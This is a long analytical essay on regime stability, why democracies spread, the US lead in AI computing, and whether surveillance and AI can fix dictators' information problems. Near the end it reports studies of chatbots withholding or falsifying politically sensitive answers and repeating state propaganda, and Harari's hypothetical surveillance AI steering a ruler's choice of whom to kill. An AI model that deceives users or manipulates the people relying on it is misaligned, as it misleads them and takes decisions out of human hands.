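*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* compares similar regimes in different periods more directly. It places each country on a map with two dimensions, one running from autocracy to democracy and the other showing the balance between a state's capacity to run elections and its civil liberties. It then measures how long countries starting at each point take to move a short distance away.

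Between 1900 and 1930, one of the two most stable regions was in the middle of the map, and it contained colonies such as South Africa and monarchies such as Hungary and Japan. The area around it became much less stable after 1930, and by 1960–1990 the stable regions were the two extremes. Waiting times at the autocratic end rose to as much as double their earlier values, and Albania hardly moved at all. Both extremes have remained the most stable regions since 1990, though less firmly than before, and only the democratic one has been stable throughout.

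Someone who fitted a Markov chain in 1930 would therefore have expected constitutional monarchies and colonies to last, and would have been badly wrong about the next thirty years. Optimists can reasonably point to the persistence of the democratic region, but the study has a censoring problem: it leaves out countries that never moved away during the period of observation. Because those are the most stable cases, the averages are too low, and the error may differ between regions. The distance that counts as moving away is also small, about a hundredth of the largest one-year jump in the data, so a country can move away without what most people would call a change of regime.

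The study also casts doubt on the assumption that history before the current year is irrelevant. It finds that the share of stays lasting longer than *t* years is roughly proportional to 1/*t*. If so, a country that has stayed put for *T* years will stay put for another *y* with a probability of about *T* / (*T* + *y*), as in Gott's rule. A country that has not moved for five years has a one in three chance of staying put for ten more, and one that has not moved for fifty years has an 83% chance. In Klimm's chain, a full autocracy has a 78% chance of keeping its score for ten more years, whether it has already kept it for five years or fifty.

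This does not prove that countries become more stable with time, since a mixture of durable and fragile countries can produce a similar pattern. Either way, forecasters should give more weight to a regime's age than Klimm's model does.

Pirker-Diaz, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws of political regime dynamics*, found another sign that the past matters. They measured how far countries move over time on 25 indicators of electoral democracy. In a random walk, where each step is independent of the last, the typical distance doubles when the time quadruples. Mixed regimes behave roughly like this. The distance grows more slowly for democracies and stable autocracies, and faster for autocracies that have begun to destabilise. Changes in these destabilising autocracies may build on one another, so that a year of opening up makes another more likely. If so, knowing the direction of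 last year's change would improve a forecast, but Klimm's chain does not use that information.

### How long a change would take to notice

All these tests use past data, so they can show that the probabilities were different in 1900, but not whether something new, such as better surveillance, is changing them now. Even a large change would take years to appear in the data.

Suppose there are always 90 autocracies, and each has a 2.5% chance a year of becoming a democracy. About 22 will do so in a decade. If that chance halved, about 11 would. Random variation typically moves such a count by about five either way, so the drop would be fairly clear after ten years. After five years, there would be about 6 transitions instead of an expected 11, a difference that could just be chance. And because transitions often come in waves, even a decade with few of them might only be a gap between waves.

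## Why did democracies prevail, and do those reasons still hold?

Democracies probably prevailed in the twentieth century partly because they grew somewhat faster than their rivals and usually won their wars, and partly because the most powerful country, the United States, was a democracy. Their economic lead has shrunk since 2000, and the United States has become less democratic. Forecasters can see such changes in the causes years before they show up in counts of fallen regimes.

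*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on these causes and argues that democracy was "evolutionarily adaptive", meaning that it spread because it gave states advantages under the conditions of the last two centuries and could retreat if those conditions change. To judge this argument, we need to know how large each advantage was and whether democracy produced it.

### Economic growth

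In theory, elected governments should be better for growth because they depend on ordinary people's support. They therefore have more reason to spend on schools and health care, and to pass reforms that a small elite would block. The best-known evidence comes from *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), which covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Average income per head in its data was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere, but that gap is weak evidence that democracy causes growth, since wealth also helps democracies survive.

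Comparing countries before and after they become democracies can also mislead, because dictatorships often fall during economic crises. Suppose a country's income stays at 100 for years, drops to 90 in a crisis and climbs back to 100 after the dictator falls. Growth rates would show an 11% gain under democracy, while average income before and after would show a small loss, even though democracy may have made no difference. Acemoglu and colleagues think this may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

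Their main method predicts a country's income from its income in the previous four years, and then checks whether democracies do better than predicted. With income in logarithms, the model is

*y*ₜ = *β* × *D*ₜ + *γ*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*₂*y*ₜ₋₂ + *γ*₃*y*ₜ₋₃ + *γ*₄*y*ₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error

where *D* is 1 for a democracy and 0 for any other state. The country effect covers lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect covers worldwide booms and recessions. The estimate of *β* is a gain of about 0.79% in the first year. Most of each gain carries over into the next year, so the gains accumulate. The four *γ*s add up to 0.963, which makes the eventual total

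0.79% / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%

Most of this arrives within 25 years, when the estimated gain is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5% to 27%.

The calculation assumes that countries about to become democracies would not have grown faster anyway than others with similar recent incomes. Acemoglu and colleagues call this assumption strong but plausible, and they check the result in two other ways. First, they give more weight to autocracies whose recent incomes made them likely candidates for democracy, and find a gain of 20% to 25%. Second, they look at regional waves of democracy. A country is more likely to become a democracy when its neighbours do, for reasons unrelated to its own economy, so growth that accompanies a wave is better evidence that democracy raises incomes. With this method they find a gain of about 25%.

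But a regional wave can bring economic changes as well as elections. The eastern European countries that became democracies around 1990 also gave up central planning and gained access to Western markets. Acemoglu and colleagues try to separate democracy from regional economic shocks, though it is hard to be sure they fully succeed. The Atlantic Council's *Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (2025) puts the gain lower, at 8.8% over twenty years, and Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) describes the evidence for a causal effect as "at best weak". Democracy probably does help growth, but the true effect could easily be half the headline figure.

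Even the full 20% over 25 years is only about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. A difference of that size would have mattered in the Cold War. *The End of the Democratic Century* (Mounk and Foa 2018) reports that Soviet income per head fell from two-thirds of the western European level in 1950 to less than half in 1989, so western Europe grew at least 0.7 points a year faster. However, the Soviet Union was also a planned economy, so its failure is weak evidence about autocracies that rely heavily on markets, such as China.

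The fastest-growing autocracies may also matter more than the average one. Existential Crunch's *Democratic Resilience* describes a 2024 study by Millemaci and colleagues, which found that autocracies grow more slowly on average but include most of the extreme cases, both good and bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth averages 2.5% a year in fifty democracies, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 2% in fifty autocracies, with a standard deviation of 3. If growth follows a bell curve, four or five autocracies will grow faster than 6% a year, about as many will shrink by more than 2%, and probably no democracy will do either. Most of the autocracies would grow more slowly than the average democracy, but the democracies' main rival would be whichever large autocracy did best.

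Innovation could keep democracies ahead in the long run, if free debate produces more new ideas. Von Knebel cites one study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies less innovative, and two others that found no such link. These results are too mixed to assume that a country will fall behind technologically just because it is an autocracy.

### Victory in war

In 1992 the political scientist David Lake reported that democracies had won about four in five of their wars against autocracies since 1816. He argued that autocratic rulers take more from their economies for themselves, which leaves their states poorer and their people less willing to fight for them.

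Dan Reiter and Allan Stam offered a different explanation in *Democracies at War* (2002). They found that democracies won 93% of the wars they started and 63% of those in which another state attacked them, while dictatorships won 60% and 34%, respectively. Reiter and Stam thought that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully, because they are likely to lose office after a defeat and because public debate exposes bad plans, and that democratic soldiers fight with more initiative. *Democratic Resilience* adds, from a 2018 review by Hal Brands, that autocrats keep tight control of their officers to prevent coups, whereas democracies can let commanders make their own decisions.

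A country can build an impressive record just by choosing its wars carefully. Suppose all armies are equally good and chances of victory are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If democracies start only wars they have at least an 80% chance of winning, they will win 90% of them. Autocracies that settle for a 50% chance will win 75%. Good judgement is an advantage, but it helps less when a country has no choice about whether to fight.

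In a 2002 article, Michael Desch doubted that the type of government mattered much. He argued that many of the wars in these studies were poor tests because one side was far stronger or cared far more about the outcome, or because democracies and autocracies fought on the same side. The sample is also small, since democracies started only about fifteen of the wars that Reiter and Stam counted. In 2009, Alexander Downes added wars that ended in a draw and separated countries that joined a war later from those that began it, and found that democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win.

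Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long studied individual battles and concluded in 2004 that better-educated soldiers, good relations between generals and governments, and Western culture largely accounted for democracies' apparent advantage. Von Knebel notes that it remains unclear whether democracy causes such traits or results from them. If an autocracy can educate its recruits and trust its generals, it can have much of the advantage without holding elections. The second is harder for a dictator, because the freedom a general needs to win battles may also let him seize power.

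Democracies have at least one military advantage that has survived more scrutiny. Established democracies rarely or never fight each other, so a democracy surrounded by other democracies has fewer enemies, though this does nothing to bring down dictatorships.

### The winner's form of government

In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains the spread of democracy mainly by sudden changes in the balance of power. When a great power rises quickly, it can impose its form of government on weaker states or reward them for adopting it, and other countries copy that system because it seems to work.

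The victory of the Western Allies in 1918 led to new parliamentary republics in central and eastern Europe, but most were gone twenty years later. During the Great Depression, democracies looked weak and Nazi Germany appeared to be recovering, so fascism attracted imitators. In 1945, the Western democracies and the Soviet Union both won. West Germany and Japan became democracies under Western occupation, while communism spread through the countries the Soviet army had occupied. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no serious rival, and democracy spread again.

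Autocracy also spreads when autocratic powers are rising, as it did in the 1930s and with the Soviet gains after 1945. If democracy had spread only because people everywhere prefer it, the balance of power should have mattered less.

Mounk and Foa describe how this worked. The prospect of joining the European Union or the World Trade Organization encouraged reform in eastern Europe, Turkey, Thailand and South Korea. Western sanctions arguably helped to bring down the Serbian president Slobodan Milošević. Television also contributed, as Soviet viewers of *Dallas* compared the lives of its Texan oil family with their own. The Atlantic Council makes a similar point about Mexico, whose leaders wanted free trade with the United States, and argues that accepting democracy was part of what they had to do to get it.

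The theory doesn't explain the large wave of democratisation that began in Portugal in 1974, when no democratic great power had just won a major struggle and the United States was losing in Vietnam. Great-power shocks also don't explain why democracies won their struggles in the first place. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Shifting Economic Power Balance Topple Democracy?* suggests that the West's faster growth may have hastened the Soviet collapse. If so, growth was the deeper cause, and it worked by shifting power towards the West. But the growth may itself have owed a lot to America's size, resources and safety from invasion.

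In a future upheaval, the same process could favour autocracy if the stronger neighbour were China.

### Autocracies' share of world income

The economic side of that balance has already shifted far. Mounk and Foa used Freedom House's ratings of countries as "free", "partly free" or "not free". Human Progress' *Democracy’s Recent Regress* reports figures from V-Dem, which counts more countries as autocracies. Nord and colleagues instead average the world's scores on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, weighting each country by the size of its economy.

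| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| "Not free" countries' share of world income (Mounk and Foa) | 12% in 1990 | 33% by 2018 |
| Autocracies' share of world GDP (Human Progress) | 24% in 1992 | 46% in 2022 |
| Average democracy score, weighted by GDP (Nord and colleagues) | 0.60 in 2000 | about 0.38 in 2025 |

For comparison, the share of the Soviet Union and its satellites peaked at 13% in the 1950s, according to Mounk and Foa. Today's autocracies matter far more to the world economy, though they are not a single bloc. Human Progress reports that democracies did 21% of their trade with autocracies in 1999 and 35% in 2022, so sanctions are now more expensive for the countries that impose them.

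These figures exaggerate how well autocracy has performed. Democracy Without Borders points out that autocracies' share has risen both because countries such as China have grown and because other countries have become autocracies. When V-Dem reclassified India as an autocracy, India's whole economy was added to the autocracies' share, although India built much of that economy as a democracy. The rise shows that autocracies have more resources than they used to, but only China's growth is good evidence that autocracy can produce them.

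The 46% figure is also based on purchasing power parity, which adjusts for things like haircuts and houses costing less in poor countries. By that measure, China's economy overtook America's in about 2014. Purchasing power parity is a sensible way to compare living standards, but a government pays world prices for foreign machinery. At market exchange rates, autocracies' share is smaller.

In 2018 Mounk and Foa predicted that within five years the "not free" countries would have a larger share of world income than the Western liberal democracies. V-Dem's 46% can't confirm this, because it includes countries such as India that Freedom House rates as partly free. Axios' *The economics behind the demise of democracy* (2018) reports that they also predicted more than 1.5 billion people would live in economically mature autocracies by 2022, up from about 34 million in 1995. Whatever the exact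 numbers, people in poor countries who want prosperity can now look to autocracies as well as democracies for a model.

Mounk and Foa recognised that the trend might not last, because China has heavy debts and an ageing population. Even if it does, a smaller share of world income doesn't make a democracy poor. France would still be rich if China's economy doubled, and the evidence that wealth protects democracies is about a country's own income. China's rise therefore threatens the spread of democracy more than its survival in rich countries.

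### Backsliding in the United States

If American power helped to spread democracy, it matters whether the United States still wants to use its power that way and whether other countries still see it as a model. The large fall in its V-Dem score in 2025 is a bad sign on both counts. Nord and colleagues find the worst damage in Congress's ability to restrain the president, a score that fell by a third in one year to its lowest point in over a century. Freedom House still rates the country as free but found that its decline was among the largest of any free country, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Freedom House’s Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide*.

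Declines like this often reverse. *Democratic Resilience* describes a study by Nord and others of every turn towards autocracy between 1900 and 2023. In 52% of them, the country soon became more democratic again, and over the last thirty years the figure was 73%. These percentages include autocracies that became harsher and then less harsh, and democracies that broke down before recovering, so they conflict less than they seem to with the finding by Boese and colleagues that most backsliding democracies eventually break down. They give some reason to expect the United States to recover, but a recovery in this sense might come only after its democracy had failed.

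A temporary decline could still do lasting harm abroad. A government in eastern Europe that made reforms in the 1990s could expect American support to last for many years, but a government considering reform today has to consider that any American election might change that policy.

### The lead in AI computing

Democracies still have a large lead in some advanced technologies, and computing capacity for artificial intelligence is probably the clearest case. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, compares one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

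Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and used the amount of heat those units could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimated that Horinger's capacity was equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI hardware, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or between 3% and 12% given the uncertainty about Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would be an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

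That comparison covers only two sites, but national figures also favour the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the country had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while China had 15%. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of high-speed memory to ease by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to extend its lead in computing per gigabyte of memory.

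China is much closer on other measures. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts total data-centre capacity, including ordinary computing, at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. It also places Chinese AI models at the frontier, so the shortage of chips has not stopped Chinese developers from competing. China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026).

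Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that they have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s this year, and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is twelve times Horinger's capacity and nearly equal to Colossus 2's. Counting only the chips in China therefore understates the computing power China can use, though foreign governments could cut off this access.

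Much of the American lead also depends on export controls, which limit the chips China can buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. A change in American policy could therefore shrink the lead quickly, even if neither country became more or less inventive.

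The lead is good evidence that autocracies have not yet overtaken democracies. It is much weaker evidence that democracy produces better technology, because the lead comes from a few companies and from suppliers in a few allied countries. It also helps democracy only while the countries that hold it remain democratic, since a United States that became an autocracy would still have its data centers, including Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

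### Did democracy spread because it was adaptive?

Von Knebel argues that democracy began because rulers needed citizens to fight in mass armies, pay for wars and work in industries that required education, and gave them the vote in return. Economic growth also made democracy less frightening to the rich. Where incomes were more equal, the poor had less reason to demand heavy taxes, and owners who could move their money abroad were partly protected from such taxes. Oil wells can't be moved, which may help to explain why the Gulf states became rich without becoming democratic. Automation could reduce rulers' need for soldiers and workers, and von Knebel concludes that democracy might then lose its advantage.

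In the review, Von Knebel rejects the theory that rulers gave way because their subjects had guns, since well-armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but the rebels of 2011 needed NATO air support to defeat Muammar Gaddafi. Von Knebel also admits that democracy is too recent to provide much data.

But the choice of cases favours the conclusion. The review concentrates on transitions that rulers began or assisted and leaves out revolutions, so it is unsurprising that it finds democracy arose from the needs of elites. Treisman looked at transitions more broadly and found that most happened by mistake, for example because a dictator called an election and misjudged the result. This doesn't rule out an evolutionary explanation, since useful mutations are accidents too, but the evidence has to show that accidental democracies survived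 because they outperformed their rivals.

The review also mostly sets aside the influence of democratic neighbours, treating it as less central and harder for policy to change. That leaves out much of what a rival explanation like Gunitsky's would predict. Many European countries extended the vote around major wars, as von Knebel notes, which fits the idea that governments were rewarding their soldiers. But democratic great powers also won in 1918 and 1945, so we can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

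The argument about the future is weaker where von Knebel treats it as established that democracies will have no edge in military research once AI does the inventing. Nobody knows that yet, and von Knebel says earlier that the link between democracy and innovation is poorly understood. Even if AI did remove that edge, the two systems would only be level in military research, and autocracies would need some other advantage to pull ahead. Von Knebel's main candidate, better central use of information, is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

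A better test would compare countries that needed mass armies with similar ones that did not. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 with a volunteer army. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906, after losing a war and facing a revolution. Defenders of the theory can explain Britain by fear, because Earl Grey, the prime minister who passed the 1832 reform, wanted to prevent a revolution, and they can explain Russia by its poverty. But if soldiers, taxes, schools, equality and fear can each explain a transition, it is hard to say which of them democracy needs to survive.

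## Do dictators fall because they are badly informed, and can technology cure that?

Bad information probably helps bring down some dictators, and technology can supply some of the information they lack, but it is much less likely to predict a revolution. If most transitions to democracy happened because a ruler made a mistake, as Treisman found, better information might have kept quite a few autocrats in power. It would not have saved them all, because coups and foreign interventions cause about half of regime breakdowns, and a ruler can see an invasion coming without being able to stop it.

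Economists have described three things an autocrat struggles to find out: who is loyal, how many people would join a revolt, and what is happening in the economy. Surveillance and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) help with some of these more than others.

### Who is loyal?

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the more carefully they hide what they think. A ruler who can punish any critic therefore hears praise from friends and enemies alike, and learns nothing from it. Wintrobe's dictator responds partly by overpaying the people whose support matters most, such as generals, because he cannot tell which of them would stay loyal for less.

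The same trade-off applies to the public. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that censorship stops unhappy people from finding one another, but also stops the government from learning how unhappy they are. Some autocracies therefore quietly run opinion polls that only officials may read.

Digital surveillance lets a ruler watch what people do instead of asking them what they think. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) lists many of the methods. Russia screens internet traffic with probes on the national cables. Kazakhstan tried to make every internet user install a certificate that would have let the government read encrypted traffic. The Israeli spyware Pegasus copies files from a victim's phone, and programs like it can switch on the phone's microphone.

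Governments can now also analyse all this information cheaply. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee announced that its software quickly processes terabytes of video and has identified hundreds of suspects. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that such tools might also make a government less dependent on human agents, whose interests can differ from its own. For example, a secret policeman may invent plots to win promotion, or ignore a real one because a cousin is involved.

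All this would help a ruler catch officers already plotting, but it helps less with officers who are not plotting but would change sides if the ruler looked weak. Egypt's generals served Hosni Mubarak for decades and dropped him within three weeks of the first mass protests in 2011. Recordings of their phone calls from 2009 might have contained nothing disloyal, because the generals probably had no plan to remove him yet.

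### Ten people and a revolution

A government can misjudge its whole population too. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) studied preference falsification, his term for expressing a view in public that differs from the one you hold in private. People who dislike the government pretend to support it while the opposition seems weak, and because so many pretend, the opposition continues to seem weak.

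Iran is his best case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In June 1978 the Shah still thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was predicting victory in public, had told close associates that spring the Shah would survive.

In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of lying. The opposition becomes more attractive to join as it grows, so each person has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before he or she joins. Macy and Evtushenko discuss the sociologist Mark Granovetter's example of two groups of 100 people, which works just as well with groups of ten.

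| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the calm country | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold in the other country | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In the calm country, A protests alone. B and C would each join only if two people were already protesting, so nobody follows. In the other country, B's threshold is 1 instead of 2, so B joins A. C then joins the two of them, D joins the three, and so on until all ten are protesting. The average threshold is 4.6 in the calm country and 4.5 in the other, so a poll about how angry people were would show almost no difference between them.

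The calm country can also have a revolution without any change in B. If a false rumour convinces B and C that two people are already protesting, they both join A.

Kuran measures the hidden danger with a number that he calls revolutionary potential. If nobody openly opposes the government at first, it is the share of people who would end up in opposition minus the share that people would have to expect before the movement could grow by itself. Where it takes an expected 50% to start a movement that reaches 80%, the potential is 0.3. Where 20% is enough to bring in everyone, it is 0.8. Both countries look perfectly peaceful. (Kuran also gives influential people more weight, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village.)

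Surveillance can help a ruler here without measuring anybody's threshold. Arresting A prevents the revolution in both countries, and so does keeping A's protest out of the news. Police who read messages as people send them are more likely to act in time than police who wait for an informer's report. With very good data, they might also find someone later in the chain whose refusal to join would end the revolution. If F's threshold in the other country were 6 instead of 5, for example, the revolution would stop at five people.

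Predicting the revolution is much harder. Even a program that estimated everyone's threshold to within one point could not tell these two countries apart. People may not know their own thresholds either. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article about the revolutions of 1989, argues that East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising by hiding their dislike of communism.

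Technology could also make cascades more likely. *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions* found in a computer simulation that people reveal their real views more suddenly, and in larger numbers, where power is highly centralised and communication technology is widespread. Most of the autocracies with the best surveillance meet both conditions.

The model's weak point is its assumption that protest always encourages more protest. Shamaileh (2019), in *Never out of Now*, compared survey answers that Sudanese people gave before and after the revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011. Criticism of the Sudanese government fell. Shamaileh's explanation is that the revolutions made an uprising at home look more likely to succeed, which frightened people who had just lived through a long civil war. A ruler who knew only that the neighbours' governments had fallen could easily have panicked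 for nothing. (Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's dictator, stayed in power until 2019.)

A cascade doesn't have to end the regime, either. Iran had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but this surveillance didn't prevent millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

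### Training a censor on censored speech

If people hide their views, software that learns from what they write will learn from misleading data. Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, tested how much this matters for censorship.

According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and obtained the model that a Chinese social media company uses to score how politically sensitive a post is. This let him approximate real censors' methods and test them with different training data. Accuracy hardly improved when he added more posts from the censored network, even a great many more, but it improved significantly when he added uncensored posts on similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter.

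In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang reports that the software becomes less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increase. Accuracy falls further in a crisis, when the government needs the software most, because people start to write things they used to keep to themselves and the software has few examples to go on. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in a later version of the work, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

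A government could copy what worked in the experiment and train its automated censors on foreign posts. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that this has limits, because the coded language on Weibo and WeChat may not resemble anything on Twitter. But I think the bigger reason to doubt Yang's result is its age. A current language model has already learned from text from all over the world, and a censor can tell it in plain words to flag any criticism of the party, including kinds that no Chinese citizen has yet dared to post. The shortage of examples is probably a smaller obstacle now than in 2023. Automated censorship is also an established business, and Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, analysed one system that a leading Chinese company developed and sells.

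Better censorship would still not tell the government what people think. Even a censor that found every forbidden post would miss the views of people who are too frightened to post anything, and there will be more of these people as censorship improves.

### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian make a different objection, one that would apply even if people hid nothing. Any program that scores people for risk needs a cut-off. A low cut-off leads the police to harass harmless people and make new enemies, while a high one misses real opponents.

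But active dissidents are rare. In their example, a program that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat. If officials check every name by hand, they lose the speed that made the program attractive.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". They may be right about perfection, but their claim about computing power goes too far. A program that was wrong about only one person in 10,000 would flag about 100 innocent people along with the ten, and a frightened government might be willing to arrest all 110. A second program could also check the names instead of human officials.

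The arithmetic is also much kinder to a ruler who is worried about a coup. Imagine 100 senior officers, ten of whom are plotting. An informer who is right 80% of the time would name eight of the plotters and 18 loyal officers. A program that is right 95% of the time would name nine or ten plotters and four or five loyal officers, so about two thirds of its suspects would be guilty instead of less than a third. Coups have ended far more regimes than popular revolts have, so this may be where surveillance helps autocrats most. (The plotters will of course know about the program, and will leave their phones at home.)

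Even accurate systems depend on the officials who run them. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022, depositors in Henan province who wanted to protest about their frozen savings reportedly found that local officials had turned their codes red. Anyone in Beijing who looked at the data would have seen a cluster of health risks rather than a banking scandal. That November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. If the government already had data showing how angry people were, it didn't act on that data until they protested.

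### What planners cannot know

One of Farrell's readers compared Yang's result to an old joke in which the Soviets, after communism has conquered the world, keep Finland capitalist so that somebody still knows what things cost.

The joke is about a problem that the economist Friedrich Hayek described in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much of what an economy needs to know consists of small facts about particular places and moments, such as which machine is idle or which customer would accept a substitute. Nobody has all these facts, and many change before anyone could report them. Hayek argued that prices let people respond to such facts without knowing them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economise, although few of them know why. A planner who abolishes the market loses the prices that guide these decisions.

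Computers have weakened part of this argument. Sales records, phone locations and satellite images now show a government many facts that used to stay local. A ruler could also use them to check whether officials are lying, as local leaders did in China's Great Leap Forward, when they reported enormous harvests and tens of millions of people starved. In a 2022 study, the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with the amount of night-time light that satellites recorded, and estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by up to about a third. A dictator could make the same comparison. The study doesn't show whether rulers believed the official figures, though, since some of the exaggeration may have been meant for foreigners.

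But data about what people buy today don't show what they would buy at other prices, or what somebody might invent next year. That knowledge doesn't exist yet, so no sensor can collect it. This is a serious problem for a planned economy, but a much smaller one for China, which lets markets set most prices.

### Spirals of delusion

Better sensors don't help if the people who supply the data have reasons to distort it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) start from this point in *Spirals of Delusion* and argue that AI may leave autocrats worse informed. They were answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote in 2018 that the desire to concentrate all information in one place had handicapped dictatorships in the twentieth century but "may become their decisive advantage" in the twenty-first.

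As Farrell restates the argument, officials manipulate any figure that affects their careers, and an algorithm that learns from those figures will reproduce the distortions. Its decisions then produce new data that seem to show it was right. In an invented example, two towns have equally many critics of the government, but police files list 60 in one and 40 in the other because more officers used to work in the first. A program sends officers to each town in proportion to its recorded critics. The first town gets 60% of the officers, who find 60% of the new critics, so the files will show the same imbalance after twenty years, and collecting more data in this way will never correct it.

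Democracies have biased algorithms too, but journalists can expose them and the people they harm can sue. In an autocracy, someone who points out that the system is wrong may be accusing a powerful person of failure. This argument seems right to me, but it shows only that errors will last longer in autocracies. It doesn't show that autocrats will know less than they did when they relied on frightened subordinates. Farrell himself describes the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims".

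The ruler may also prefer not to hear what subordinates know. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models a dictator who represses opponents and therefore has more to lose by falling from power. In the model, this leads the dictator to choose subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes serious blunders more likely. In disasters of this kind, some subordinates often know better but have no chance to stop the decision, so a better database would not have helped them.

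### Language models in censored countries

Rulers and their officials will increasingly get their information from language models, and several recent studies suggest that censorship affects the models' answers.

Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and a colleague at Princeton asked four Chinese chatbots and five American ones 145 politically sensitive questions. They repeated the experiment more than 100 times because a chatbot's answer to the same question can change from day to day. According to *Inside the Black Box* (2026), the Chinese chatbots routinely withheld or falsified answers, even when the questions were in English.

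The damage can spread to harmless subjects. Pan told Truex that she once asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about tickets and opening times for a section of the Great Wall. When the conversation got to Mao Zedong, the whole chat disappeared. Roberts has found that DeepSeek refuses some questions about Chinese legal documents and gets others wrong. Those questions are closer to the work a government might want it to do.

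Authoritarian governments can influence the output of American models too. Fortune (2026) describes an audit that used 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet tended to describe countries with little press freedom more favourably in the country's main language than in English, probably because state media supply much of the text in that language. An official who uses that language to ask a foreign model about conditions in the country may therefore get back some of the government's own propaganda. The article also covers an Oversight Board report, which found that American models sometimes applied authoritarian countries' political restrictions to users elsewhere.

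These studies tested the public versions of the models, however, and a government doesn't have to use those. Some of the censorship comes from filters added on top of the model, as with Pan's vanishing chat, and officials could switch those off for themselves. They could not so easily undo the effect of the training text because, as Pan says, censors have already screened digital text in simplified Chinese before any company trains a model on it. Nobody seems to have measured whether officials who use such models make worse decisions, and the delusion argument depends on that. The two older GPT models in the audit are also several generations behind those in use today.

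Pan also doubts that AI will necessarily make it easier for a government to find out what is going on. The models help it read everything, but they also add to what it has to read by helping everyone else write more.

### An adviser that can mislead

Harari has since become more doubtful about the advantages for dictators. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, he argues that a ruler who relies on an algorithm to detect traitors may end up in its power. He imagines a leader whose surveillance system reports that the defence minister is about to kill him, and asks permission to kill the minister first. Refusing will get the leader killed if the warning is true, but agreeing in effect lets the system choose who belongs to the government.

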